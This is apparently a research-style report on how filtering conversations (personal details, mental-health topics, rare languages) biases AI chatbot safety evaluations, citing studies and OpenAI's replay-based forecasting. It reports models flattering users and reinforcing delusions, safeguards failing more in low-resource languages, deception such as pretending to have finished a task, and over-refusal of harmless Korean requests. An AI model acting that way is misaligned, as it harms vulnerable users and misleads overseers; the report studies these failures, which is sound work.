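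If the evaluator instead has a model write a new answer to the stripped conversation, neither the model nor the grader is told about the anorexia. Litvak and Liu's results suggest that the new answer is more likely to harm her, but the grader is less likely to notice. The evaluation also no longer tests whether the model would have acted on what she told it.

Removing details can also make a good answer look bad. A detailed answer about a dangerous drug dose may be appropriate for a nurse but look reckless once the filter has removed her profession. *CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tests requests whose safety depends on the situation. It pairs each of 450 harmful-looking requests with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each combination, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page. In financial and health advice, the available evidence suggests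 that hidden failures are more common than good answers that look bad, at least when many users are vulnerable.

The effect of sanitizing is probably smaller than the two-point drop in *Safe for Whom?*, where the blind grader knew nothing about the client. A sanitized conversation usually keeps some clues, and the model's answer may repeat what the filter removed from the question. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's volunteers, for example, used software to remove names and email addresses from their histories before uploading them, and the context-aware grader could still find dangers because their illnesses and habits remained. Removing only names and contact details may therefore do little harm to this kind of grading, but filters that also treat health, age, money and family as personal data are a greater danger.

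Researchers could use donated histories like these to test the inference directly. They could have the same grader score each original answer in three versions of the conversation: the full text, one without names and contact details, and one without any personal circumstances. Doctors could then review the answers whose scores changed.

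## Mental-health conversations that are rare in traffic and severe in consequence

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs that the user is considering suicide. Removing all of these messages from an evaluation sample would barely change the overall failure rate, but a bad answer to one of them could contribute to a death. The paper also reports how much an update to GPT-5 improved the answers.

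### How common these conversations are

OpenAI looked for signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania, suicidal thinking, and emotional attachment to ChatGPT that crowds out the rest of a person's life.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Out of 800 million users | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
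| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The third column multiplies the percentages by the more than 800 million users reported in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The groups overlap because one person can show several signs. In the suicide row, OpenAI counted users only if they gave explicit signs of planning or intent, but it also counted messages with implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

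### What counted as a good answer

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behavior, and more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by drafting ideal answers, rating the model's answers or commenting on the approach. Under these guides, the model should notice indirect signs of distress, calm the conversation, avoid endorsing delusions and direct people to professional help. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously, says no aircraft can do this, offers exercises for panic, and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. When users say they prefer ChatGPT to people, the model should encourage them to keep up their human relationships.

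Clinicians who rated the same answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. A compliance score from OpenAI's automated grader therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's guides, and another panel of experts might have scored the same answers differently.

### Hard test cases and real traffic

OpenAI compared the August 15 version of GPT-5 with the update it released on October 3. It reported the share of answers in difficult test conversations that complied with the guides, and estimated how much non-compliant answers fell in production traffic. The third column below is calculated from the second.

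| Subject | Compliance on hard tests, August to October | Fall in failures on hard tests | Fall in failures in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new mental-health and emotional-reliance tests around cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The August model's score of 27% therefore doesn't mean that it mishandled 73% of conversations with people showing signs of psychosis. Choosing cases this way may also make the new model look better than it is. The test will contain few conversations that the old model handled well, so it can't reveal many that the new model now gets wrong.

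The traffic figures are relative changes, and OpenAI did not publish the failure rates behind them. A 65% fall could take the rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributes the fall to additional safeguards as well as the new model.

No fixed rule converts results on hard tests into results in traffic, or the reverse. Failures in the psychosis category fell by 89% on the hard tests but by 65% in traffic, while for suicide the two falls were similar. Even hard tests on the same subject give different results. Failures fell by 47% and 44% on the addendum's two self-harm tests, which check only for content OpenAI's policies forbid, compared with 61% in the table.

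*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, on both test questions and real conversations. Ash gave direct answers in 11.3% of runs on a set of 30 questions about suicide. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed three (0.015%) in which a user at risk of self-harm received no crisis resources. The difficulty of the test questions explains only part of this gap. The researchers ran the test without Ash's separate safety software and counted any direct answer, even to low-risk questions. In the real conversations, they counted only missing crisis resources and divided by all conversations, whatever the subject.

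Developers still need hard tests because possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in only 0.01% of messages, so finding 1,000 examples would take about ten million random messages. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI added its mental-health and emotional-reliance tests to the standard checks it runs before each release. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, objected that OpenAI discloses "vanishingly little detail" about these tests beyond the category names. Outsiders therefore can't judge how closely the test cases resemble real use.

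OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from production. This is another hard test, although its requests came from real users.

### What a topic filter removes

Suppose an evaluator has a million messages and removes the 500 that contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The model fails on 0.1% of the remaining messages, so the evaluator reports a 0.1% failure rate. The true rate also depends on how the model handled the 500.

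| Failure rate in the 500 removed messages | Failures removed | True overall rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50 | 0.105% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 250 | 0.125% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 500 | 0.150% | 0.1% |

The error in the reported rate can't exceed 0.05 percentage points, because the filter removed only 0.05% of the messages. But because the filter removed all the evidence about suicidal users, the reported rate is the same whether the model handled every one of them well or failed them all.

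A model can fail rarely across all traffic but much more often when it answers people at risk. Williams and colleagues found 3.7 cases of unsafe help with self-harm per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, a rate of 0.0037%. If 50 in every 100,000 messages still showed signs of suicidal thinking, and all the failures were answers to those messages, the model failed on about 7% of them, or one in 14. This is only a rough calculation, because the two figures come from different periods and use different definitions.

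A random sample can include these mental-health messages and still have too few to measure their failure rate. A sample of 10,000 messages will contain about five. If a failure occurs in 1% of these messages, an evaluator needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which means randomly sampling about 600,000 messages. Treating them as a separate stratum and sampling more of them takes much less work.

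A topic filter also removes more of some people's conversations than others'. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), mental health accounted for 5.7% of conversations among participants with high scores on a depression questionnaire, compared with 3.1% among the rest. In a random set of conversations unrelated to health, the study found no reliable difference between the two groups in ChatGPT's sycophancy (how readily it flattered or agreed with users). It suggests that the differences in ChatGPT's style are tied to health and emotional support. An evaluator who had dropped those topics might wrongly conclude that ChatGPT treats depressed users the same as everyone else.

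### Deciding which conversations count

Anyone who wants to remove mental-health conversations from a sample or study them separately must first define them. According to epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), a summary for clinicians, McBain and colleagues applied two definitions to 620,699 WildChat conversations. The narrow definition, which required a real person seeking help with a psychological problem, covered 0.21% of conversations, while the broad one, which required only some mental-health content, covered 4.90%. A filter could therefore remove about 1,300 conversations or about 30,400, depending on the definition.

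Errors by the AI classifier add to the uncertainty. In a test on 370 conversations that people had also judged, it flagged about 5% of those they considered unrelated to mental health. At that rate, false alarms alone could account for nearly all of the 4.90%. The rate across the whole collection is probably lower, because the 370 conversations seem to have included an unusually high share about mental health and perhaps more borderline cases.

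False alarms are a particular problem when the target is rare. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 1,090 messages, of which only 90 are relevant. If the model fails in 20% of the relevant messages and none of the false alarms, the failure rate among flagged messages will be 1.7%, about one-twelfth of the model's actual failure rate with these users.

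The ten missed messages may also be the ones the chatbot handles worst. People often express distress indirectly, and the chatbot may miss the same hints the detector misses.

The Ash study shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Stamatis and colleagues had an AI judge check each conversation four times for signs of suicide or self-harm, then sent clinicians those that Ash's safety software had not flagged.

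| Batch | Rule for flagging a conversation | Sent to clinicians | No sign of risk, according to clinicians | Risk present but no crisis resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | At least 1 of 4 checks | 276 | 231 (84%) | 3 |
| December 2025 | At least 3 of 4 checks | 68 | 33 (49%) | 0 |

The stricter rule reduced false alarms but may also have missed more people at risk, so the fall from three failures to none is not good evidence that Ash improved. In one of the three failures, the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message. Another user had invented a code of shapes, symbols and colors for self-harm and levels of danger. The safety software missed later messages written only in this code, although the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

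The two clinicians agreed in 97% of the cases they reviewed. This is much higher than the agreement among OpenAI's experts, probably because the clinicians had a simpler task. They only had to decide whether there was a risk and whether Ash had provided crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues counted a conversation as handled correctly if the safety software displayed a banner with those resources, whatever the chatbot wrote. They describe their failure rate as a lower bound because clinicians did not review the conversations that the AI judge had passed. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI.

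### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Some harmful conversations never mention suicide or an illness. A user may come to believe in a conspiracy because a chatbot keeps agreeing, or leave a partner because it told them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations like these in 1.5 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. The study used Clio, Anthropic's tool for analyzing conversations without people reading them.

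A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and excluded users with malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for three kinds of harm, from none to severe: distorted beliefs, moral judgments handed over to the AI, and important personal decisions handed over to the AI. Confirming a user's belief in a government plot against them would count as severe distortion of beliefs.

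| Measure | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs of an action that did not reflect the user's values | 0.018% | 270 |

The last two rows are probably underestimates because they include only users who revealed in the same conversation what they had done or come to believe. Some, for instance, sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say they regretted it.

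About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of harm. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of traffic. An evaluator who removes conversations on personal subjects will therefore be left with a sample dominated by the safest subjects.

The exact rates are uncertain, partly because the screening step missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations that contained a moderate or severe problem or risk factor. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but one level is the difference between moderate and severe. The rates are also hard to compare with OpenAI's. The 0.076% is a share of conversations and depends on how Claude responded, whereas OpenAI's 0.01% for psychosis and mania is a share of messages and depends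 on what the user wrote.

User ratings are not a substitute for grading. In a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Potential for harm became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude, its users or the mix of people leaving ratings had changed.

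### Signs that appear only over time

In most of the conversations where Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation continued. One group of severe cases typically lasted 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Users began with a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and they returned with a more elaborate one. A grader who saw only a few of these messages might find each answer slightly too agreeable and miss the pattern.

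Sometimes the warning sign and the dangerous request are in separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that writes short, temporary notes about serious safety concerns that ChatGPT can use later. On tests designed to be difficult, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI again reported only the improvements, not the rates before and after.

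A topic filter could make such cases impossible to recognize. Suppose a user writes on Monday about wanting to die and on Tuesday asks which bridges in New York are tallest. The filter removes Monday's conversation and keeps Tuesday's, so a grader sees a correct answer to a question about architecture. In an earlier study of simulated prompts, GPT-4o gave this kind of answer even when the user mentioned losing a job in the same message. According to Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health*, Moore, one of the researchers, then concluded that simulations were not enough and began collecting real chat logs.

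Simulations have since become more realistic, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymized information about real conversations for a study by Transluce, an AI research organization. The study, published in August 2026, covered more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Simulation lets researchers test every model on the same crisis without putting a real person at risk. But many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, as in OpenAI's hard tests.

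### Whether people should read these conversations

People tell chatbots things that they would not want a stranger to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a reviewer who felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published after GPT-5's release, OpenAI said it did not report self-harm cases to the police because of the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations, though it did have a small team read conversations in which users planned to hurt others. There is less evidence about what users expect. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) noted that little research had examined privacy concerns among people who use general chatbots for mental health.

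Reading these conversations can also harm reviewers. Sharma and colleagues warn that their paper's content can cause distress, even though it includes only summaries of conversations. And if users expect someone to read what they write, they may stop confiding in the chatbot, like patients who avoid addiction treatment because they fear exposure. The people who most need a safe answer would then be missing from the data even if evaluators removed no conversations.

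The main reply is that the same users are harmed when nobody measures how the model treats them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. In some cases, the chat log may be the only record of what a person said and how the model answered. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and later died.

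Reviewing a conversation weeks later can't help the person who wrote it, who loses some privacy mainly for the benefit of future users. That is a good reason to ask for consent. Stamatis and colleagues did so, and their clinicians needed to read fewer than 350 of the 20,000 conversations. But people in crisis may be less likely to consent, so a sample of volunteers could understate the failure rate among those at greatest risk.

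The privacy objections are much stronger against routine human reading than against measurement. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations and report that nobody viewed user data without permission. Some human review is necessary because AI graders make mistakes that only people can catch. But it can be limited to a small sample from users who have agreed to it.

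## Conversations in rare languages

A conversation can drop out of an evaluation sample because of its language, even if nothing in it is private. Some studies deliberately exclude languages other than English, as *Trust No Bot* did because its tools worked only on English. Others intend to cover every language but lose the rarer ones because the software that sorts, cleans and grades conversations handles them badly. This mostly affects low-resource languages, which have little text available for training and testing AI models. Some of these languages, such as Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, have tens of millions of speakers each.

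Leaving out only the rare languages usually changes the overall failure rate very little. If they make up 2% of traffic and the model fails three times as often in them as in other languages, the true rate is 4% higher than the measured one. An English-only filter can distort the rate more. It would remove 54% of WildChat, and if the model failed 1.5 times as often in the removed conversations as in the rest, the true rate would be 27% higher than the measured one. In both cases, the developer has no estimate of the failure rate for speakers of the missing languages.

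### How a language drops out

Developers usually sort conversations by language with a small automatic detector. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested eight of these detectors in *DIVERS-Bench*. ConLID, one of the two best, had an F1 score of 94 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences in about 200 languages. It scored 62 on a collection made up mostly of low-resource languages and 59 on tweets. Slang and careless spelling probably caused the drop on tweets, which were in larger languages. The rarity of the languages is the likelier cause of the drop on the low-resource collection, which was professionally translated. In that collection, three older detectors scored zero on the languages with the least available text. A detector that does not cover Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers, can only mislabel it or leave it unlabeled.

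Text that mixes languages is even easier to misclassify. Ojo and colleagues took each detector's two best guesses for sentences that combined two languages. The best result came from a detector that identified both languages in 16% of Basque-Spanish sentences. For Hindi and English, no published result reached 0.5%. Detectors found one of the two languages about half the time, with a strong bias toward dominant languages such as English. An English filter may therefore count a half-Hindi message as English. The English failure rate then includes some of these users, while the Hindi rate mainly covers people who write only in Hindi. A large AI model might sort such messages better, but Ojo and colleagues tested only specialized detectors, which are much cheaper to run on millions of messages.

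Tools for finding personal data have similar gaps. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested OpenAI's publicly released detector. On customer-support text, its F1 score was 0.60 out of 1 in English and between 0.53 and 0.65 in five other European languages. When finding people's names in general text, it scored 0.40 in English, 0.27 in Hindi, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. OpenAI did not design the tool for general text, so these scores probably understate how well it works on private messages. It also scored only 0.05 in Italian and 0.07 in Portuguese, so differences in alphabet don't fully explain the low scores.

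For many languages, developers can't look up how well a personal-data detector works. *REDACT* covers more languages than most tests of these detectors, but its 25 include none from sub-Saharan Africa, and that total counts Canadian French and two kinds of Portuguese separately. Presidio, the tool that WildChat's maintainers used, had an F1 score of only 0.195 across those 25. Better tools are possible. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025) combined fixed rules with an AI model for 13 low-resource locales. Their method's F1 score was 82% higher than that of conventional trained detectors and 17% higher than that of AI models without the rules. Until a developer has such a tool for a language, excluding that language may be the only way to keep its users' personal data out of the sample.

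The developer also needs a grader that can read the language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on AI graders, but only 33 used the graders in multilingual or low-resource settings. None of the 33 covered an indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages they covered were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

Even if conversations in a language get through all these steps, there may be too few of them to meet an aggregation threshold. A language with 0.05% of traffic contributes only about 50 conversations to a random sample of 100,000.

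### A gap that has closed for some models

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two studies from 2023. One found that GPT-4's safeguards failed on 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and under 1% in English. The other found that harmful answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

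In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) from Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute later repeated the second study with newer models. They collected 81,900 responses from 13 models in ten languages. The unsafe rate averaged 24.5% across three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% across four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

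| Model | Unsafe rate in low-resource languages minus rate in high-resource languages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.5 to 0.0 points |
| Llama 4, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 | −1.5 to −1.1 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 points |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +17.4 points |

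The gap was within about one percentage point for most leading models. Lee and colleagues say this was true of every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points. Mistral Large 3, EXAONE and Llama-3.1-8B account for nearly all of the average gap. The gap averages about −0.2 points across the other ten.

Lee and colleagues report that the overall difference of 2.3 points is not statistically significant, which is surprising for an experiment of this size. If they spread the responses evenly, each group had more than 24,000, and a difference of 2.3 points would be highly significant in a simple test. Their test may have accounted for the same requests recurring across models and languages. Either way, the average matters less than how the gap differs between models, because a developer needs to know the gap for its own model.

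### Two tests that still found a gap

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful requests from a standard test set, each in English and five other languages. None of the model's English responses were unsafe, but 35 of its 375 responses (9.3%) in the other languages were.

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
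| Hindi | 7 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Bengali | 8 |
| Swahili | 8 |

A result of zero in 75 requests is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. The pooled difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, although Gaikwad used the same 75 requests in each language, so the 375 responses are less informative than responses to 375 different requests would be.

Gaikwad also tried requests for copyrighted text but left them out of the results. The model reproduced song lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all. Including these requests would have made the model look safer in Yoruba only because it writes the language badly.

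Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests per language. The model refused about 90% of them in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. With so few requests, each rate is very uncertain. If the Igala rate reflects five refusals out of 14, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%.

### Why the results differ

| | Lee and colleagues | Gaikwad | Faruna |
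|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, including Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Languages of interest | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Bengali, Swahili, Hindi, Yoruba, Tagalog | Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Igala |
| Compared with | English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | English | English |
| Responses per model and language | 630 on average | 75 | 14 |
| Non-English requests | Repeated from the 2023 study | Machine translations | Written separately in each language |

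The choice of model explains much of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, as did Gaikwad, and both found a substantial gap. Gaikwad's result is therefore consistent with the finding that the gap has nearly closed for the strongest models, but it shows that developers who use small open models can't assume the gap has nearly closed for theirs.

Only Faruna's test included Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its grading probably exaggerated the gap. Faruna's software looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal in Yoruba as a harmful answer. It also counted any reply shorter than 20 words as a likely refusal, so it could miss short harmful answers. Grading errors don't explain the whole gap, because Faruna describes four harmful answers, one in each West African language.

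Faruna also wrote the West African requests separately instead of translating the English ones, and framed them differently. Faruna concludes that language was the main cause, but also reports that this framing made the model more compliant in English. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to use the same framing in every language.

Gaikwad avoided this problem by translating each request, but relied on a small machine-translation model. Keeping only the requests on which two translation systems roughly agreed changed each language's rate by at most 2.4 points. A small AI model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, graded the answers, and no native speaker checked them. Gaikwad treats the results as a lower bound because requests written for a local setting might cause more failures. But the grader could have labeled harmless answers unsafe, so the true rates may be lower.

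The larger experiment by Lee and colleagues has weaknesses too. Its comparison group includes three languages besides English, so the group average could hide a gap between English and all the other languages. The requests come from a test published in 2023, and developers may have trained newer models on it or on similar material. Bengali and Swahili also have far more text available than Igala, so a gap that has closed for them may remain for rarer languages.

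Small samples also make rankings of languages unreliable. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages in which a system had the same 10% error rate. With 100 cases per language, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, and with 400 cases, by 4.6. The differences Faruna found among the four West African languages are therefore no evidence that the model is safer in Yoruba than in Igala, although the much larger drop from English is harder to dismiss as chance.

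In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the difference between English and Korean results depended on how requests were worded. With elaborate requests that experts had refined against mostly American models, the average harm score was about 10 points lower in Korean on a scale of 0 to 100. With short, direct requests, models complied nearly as often in one language as in the other on average, but five open models complied 6.0 percentage points more often in Korean and five closed models complied 4.5 points less often. An evaluator who tested only the elaborate requests would wrongly conclude that the open models were safer in Korean.

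### When graders misread a language

All these comparisons assume that the grader is equally accurate in each language, but it often isn't. Lee and colleagues measured how well AI graders agreed with human raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 on English material and 0.65 on the same material translated into Korean. The three-model panel that did best on the original English lost accuracy on Korean, so the researchers chose a more consistent panel that included a Korean model. Agreement may be worse in languages that have less training text than Korean, which has plenty.

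The survey of AI graders cites a study across 25 languages in which the graders' verdicts were only weakly consistent, especially in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly solved the problem. In another study it cites, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when human raters disagreed. This bias was strongest in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet, so it would make a chatbot look better in the languages where evaluators have the least other evidence. GPT-4 is now an old model, but researchers still often skip the check that would show whether newer graders share the bias. In eight of the 33 papers in the survey, researchers never compared their AI grader with human judgments or known correct answers, and three of those eight papers involved grading text in low-resource languages.

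Moderation tools can miss harmful text and flag harmless text. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, using hateful statements without slurs or insults and harmless statements that resembled hate speech, such as replies condemning it. The table shows results for the two most capable systems in English and in the two languages where they did worst.

| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless text flagged | Qwen3Guard-8B: hateful text missed | PolyGuard: harmless text flagged | PolyGuard: hateful text missed |
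|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard missed most of the hateful text in Hindi, but it also flagged harmless text less often in Hindi than in English. If a developer reported only false alarms, Qwen3Guard would seem to treat Hindi speakers most fairly. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are hateful in each language, and a grader misses hateful text as often as Qwen3Guard does but raises no false alarms. The grader would report a failure rate of 4.6% in English and 1.1% in Hindi.

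False alarms have the opposite effect. PolyGuard flagged more harmless text in Arabic than in English, so a chatbot whose answers included many such harmless statements and very little real hate would look less safe in Arabic.

Larger systems did not solve the problem for every language. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each system scored a random hateful statement as more harmful than a random harmless one, where guessing would give 50%. The average across nine languages rose from 65% for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 81% for the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 54%. PolyGuard did no better in either, even though its training covered both languages. Individual native speakers classified 86% of the statements correctly in Arabic and 92% in Hindi, so the statements were not too ambiguous to judge.

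The test has limits as a guide to grading chatbots. Its statements were chosen to be difficult, and Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are designed to screen requests and answers under broad safety policies, not to detect subtle hate speech. Two of the three researchers also work for Tuteliq, which builds safety systems. But the large differences between languages are a good reason to check any grader against native speakers' judgments before comparing the failure rates it produces.

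Evaluators can also translate text into English before grading it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, one of which found that translating first detected toxic text better than multilingual classifiers did in most low-resource languages. But another study found that some harmful content changes meaning in translation, so the English version may look harmless.

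### Helpfulness, accuracy and ordinary users

A model can give few unsafe answers and still serve people poorly. Lee and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject. Some models refused the harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean as in English. Greater caution in Korean therefore made these models less useful to people with legitimate questions, but a test that counts only harmful answers would record it as an improvement.

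There is much less recent evidence on accuracy. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave answers in Hausa that described toxic local products as safe for people. The study gives examples rather than a failure rate, but a test translated from English would probably miss this kind of error, because its writers would have no reason to ask about those products. Some published accuracy figures are also hard to trust. According to the survey of AI graders, one study used three AI models to score answers to questions in Yoruba, and no human checked the scores.

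Most safety tests in low-resource languages use harmful requests translated from English. They estimate how models respond to requests for dangerous help, but most people who write to a chatbot in Hausa or Bengali are asking about everyday matters such as homework, medicine or money. A model that refuses every harmful request could still misread a question about a child's fever or give the wrong dose. The rates of unsafe responses in these tests therefore don't measure how often a model fails in the conversations that a language filter removes.

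Some researchers have begun to use more realistic questions. Gaikwad describes UbuntuGuard, a test based on questions written by 155 African experts in different fields. Its results showed that tests centered on English overstate how safe models are in other languages. But experts writing test questions are not a sample of ordinary users. A direct measurement would require native speakers to grade randomly chosen conversations in each language. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that, if the usual error rate is 10%, researchers need about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points.

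## OpenAI's replay of past conversations and the traffic it leaves out

In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will fail once people start using it. The new model responds to conversations that people had with an older one. After release, OpenAI compares the forecast with the failure rate in the new model's own conversations. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate. But OpenAI applied the same filters to both sets of conversations, so the match doesn't show whether the forecasts are accurate for the conversations it left out.

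### From an old conversation to a forecast

Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates in four steps:

1. They sampled user messages at random from eligible conversations with GPT-5.2, the previous model, and had GPT-5.4 write a new reply to each.
2. Software searched the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI was not yet tracking.
3. An AI grader checked each reply for 20 known kinds of failure. The share of replies with a particular failure became the forecast for that failure.
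4. After GPT-5.4's release, the same grader checked a sample of its real replies, and the researchers compared the two rates.

Eleven of the 20 failures are forms of forbidden content, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as pretending to have finished a task.

GPT-5.4 replaced only one reply in each conversation. If the sampled message was the user's third, GPT-5.4 received the conversation with GPT-5.2's first two replies and wrote the third. The simulation therefore can't show how the conversation would have developed if GPT-5.4 had answered from the start. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several replies in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement.

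The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, all from two weeks in March, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the actual rates already existed.

The researchers took more care with GPT-5.4. They registered their forecasts publicly before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. By then people were already using GPT-5.4, but nobody on the team had looked at its actual failure rates. When they did, they found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with. Both had made Deployment Simulation look better than it was, and the researchers disclose and correct them in the paper.

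### Which conversations OpenAI left out

The main study excluded seven kinds of traffic. The examples in the right-hand column are guesses based on what each product or setting is for.

| Excluded | What may be missing |
|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | Conversations of people who worry about privacy |
| Temporary Chats | Questions a user doesn't want in the chat history |
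| Conversations with attachments | Questions about medical reports, contracts or bank statements |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Work on confidential business documents |
| OpenAI employees' conversations | Heavy use by people who know the models well |
| API traffic, from outside software that calls the models directly | Companion apps, tutoring services and customer support |
| Codex | Long programming tasks |

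The study probably also contains few conversations from small companies or universities that subscribe to ChatGPT Business or ChatGPT Edu. It used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and OpenAI states in its help page *What if I want to keep my history on* that by default it does not train on data from either product.

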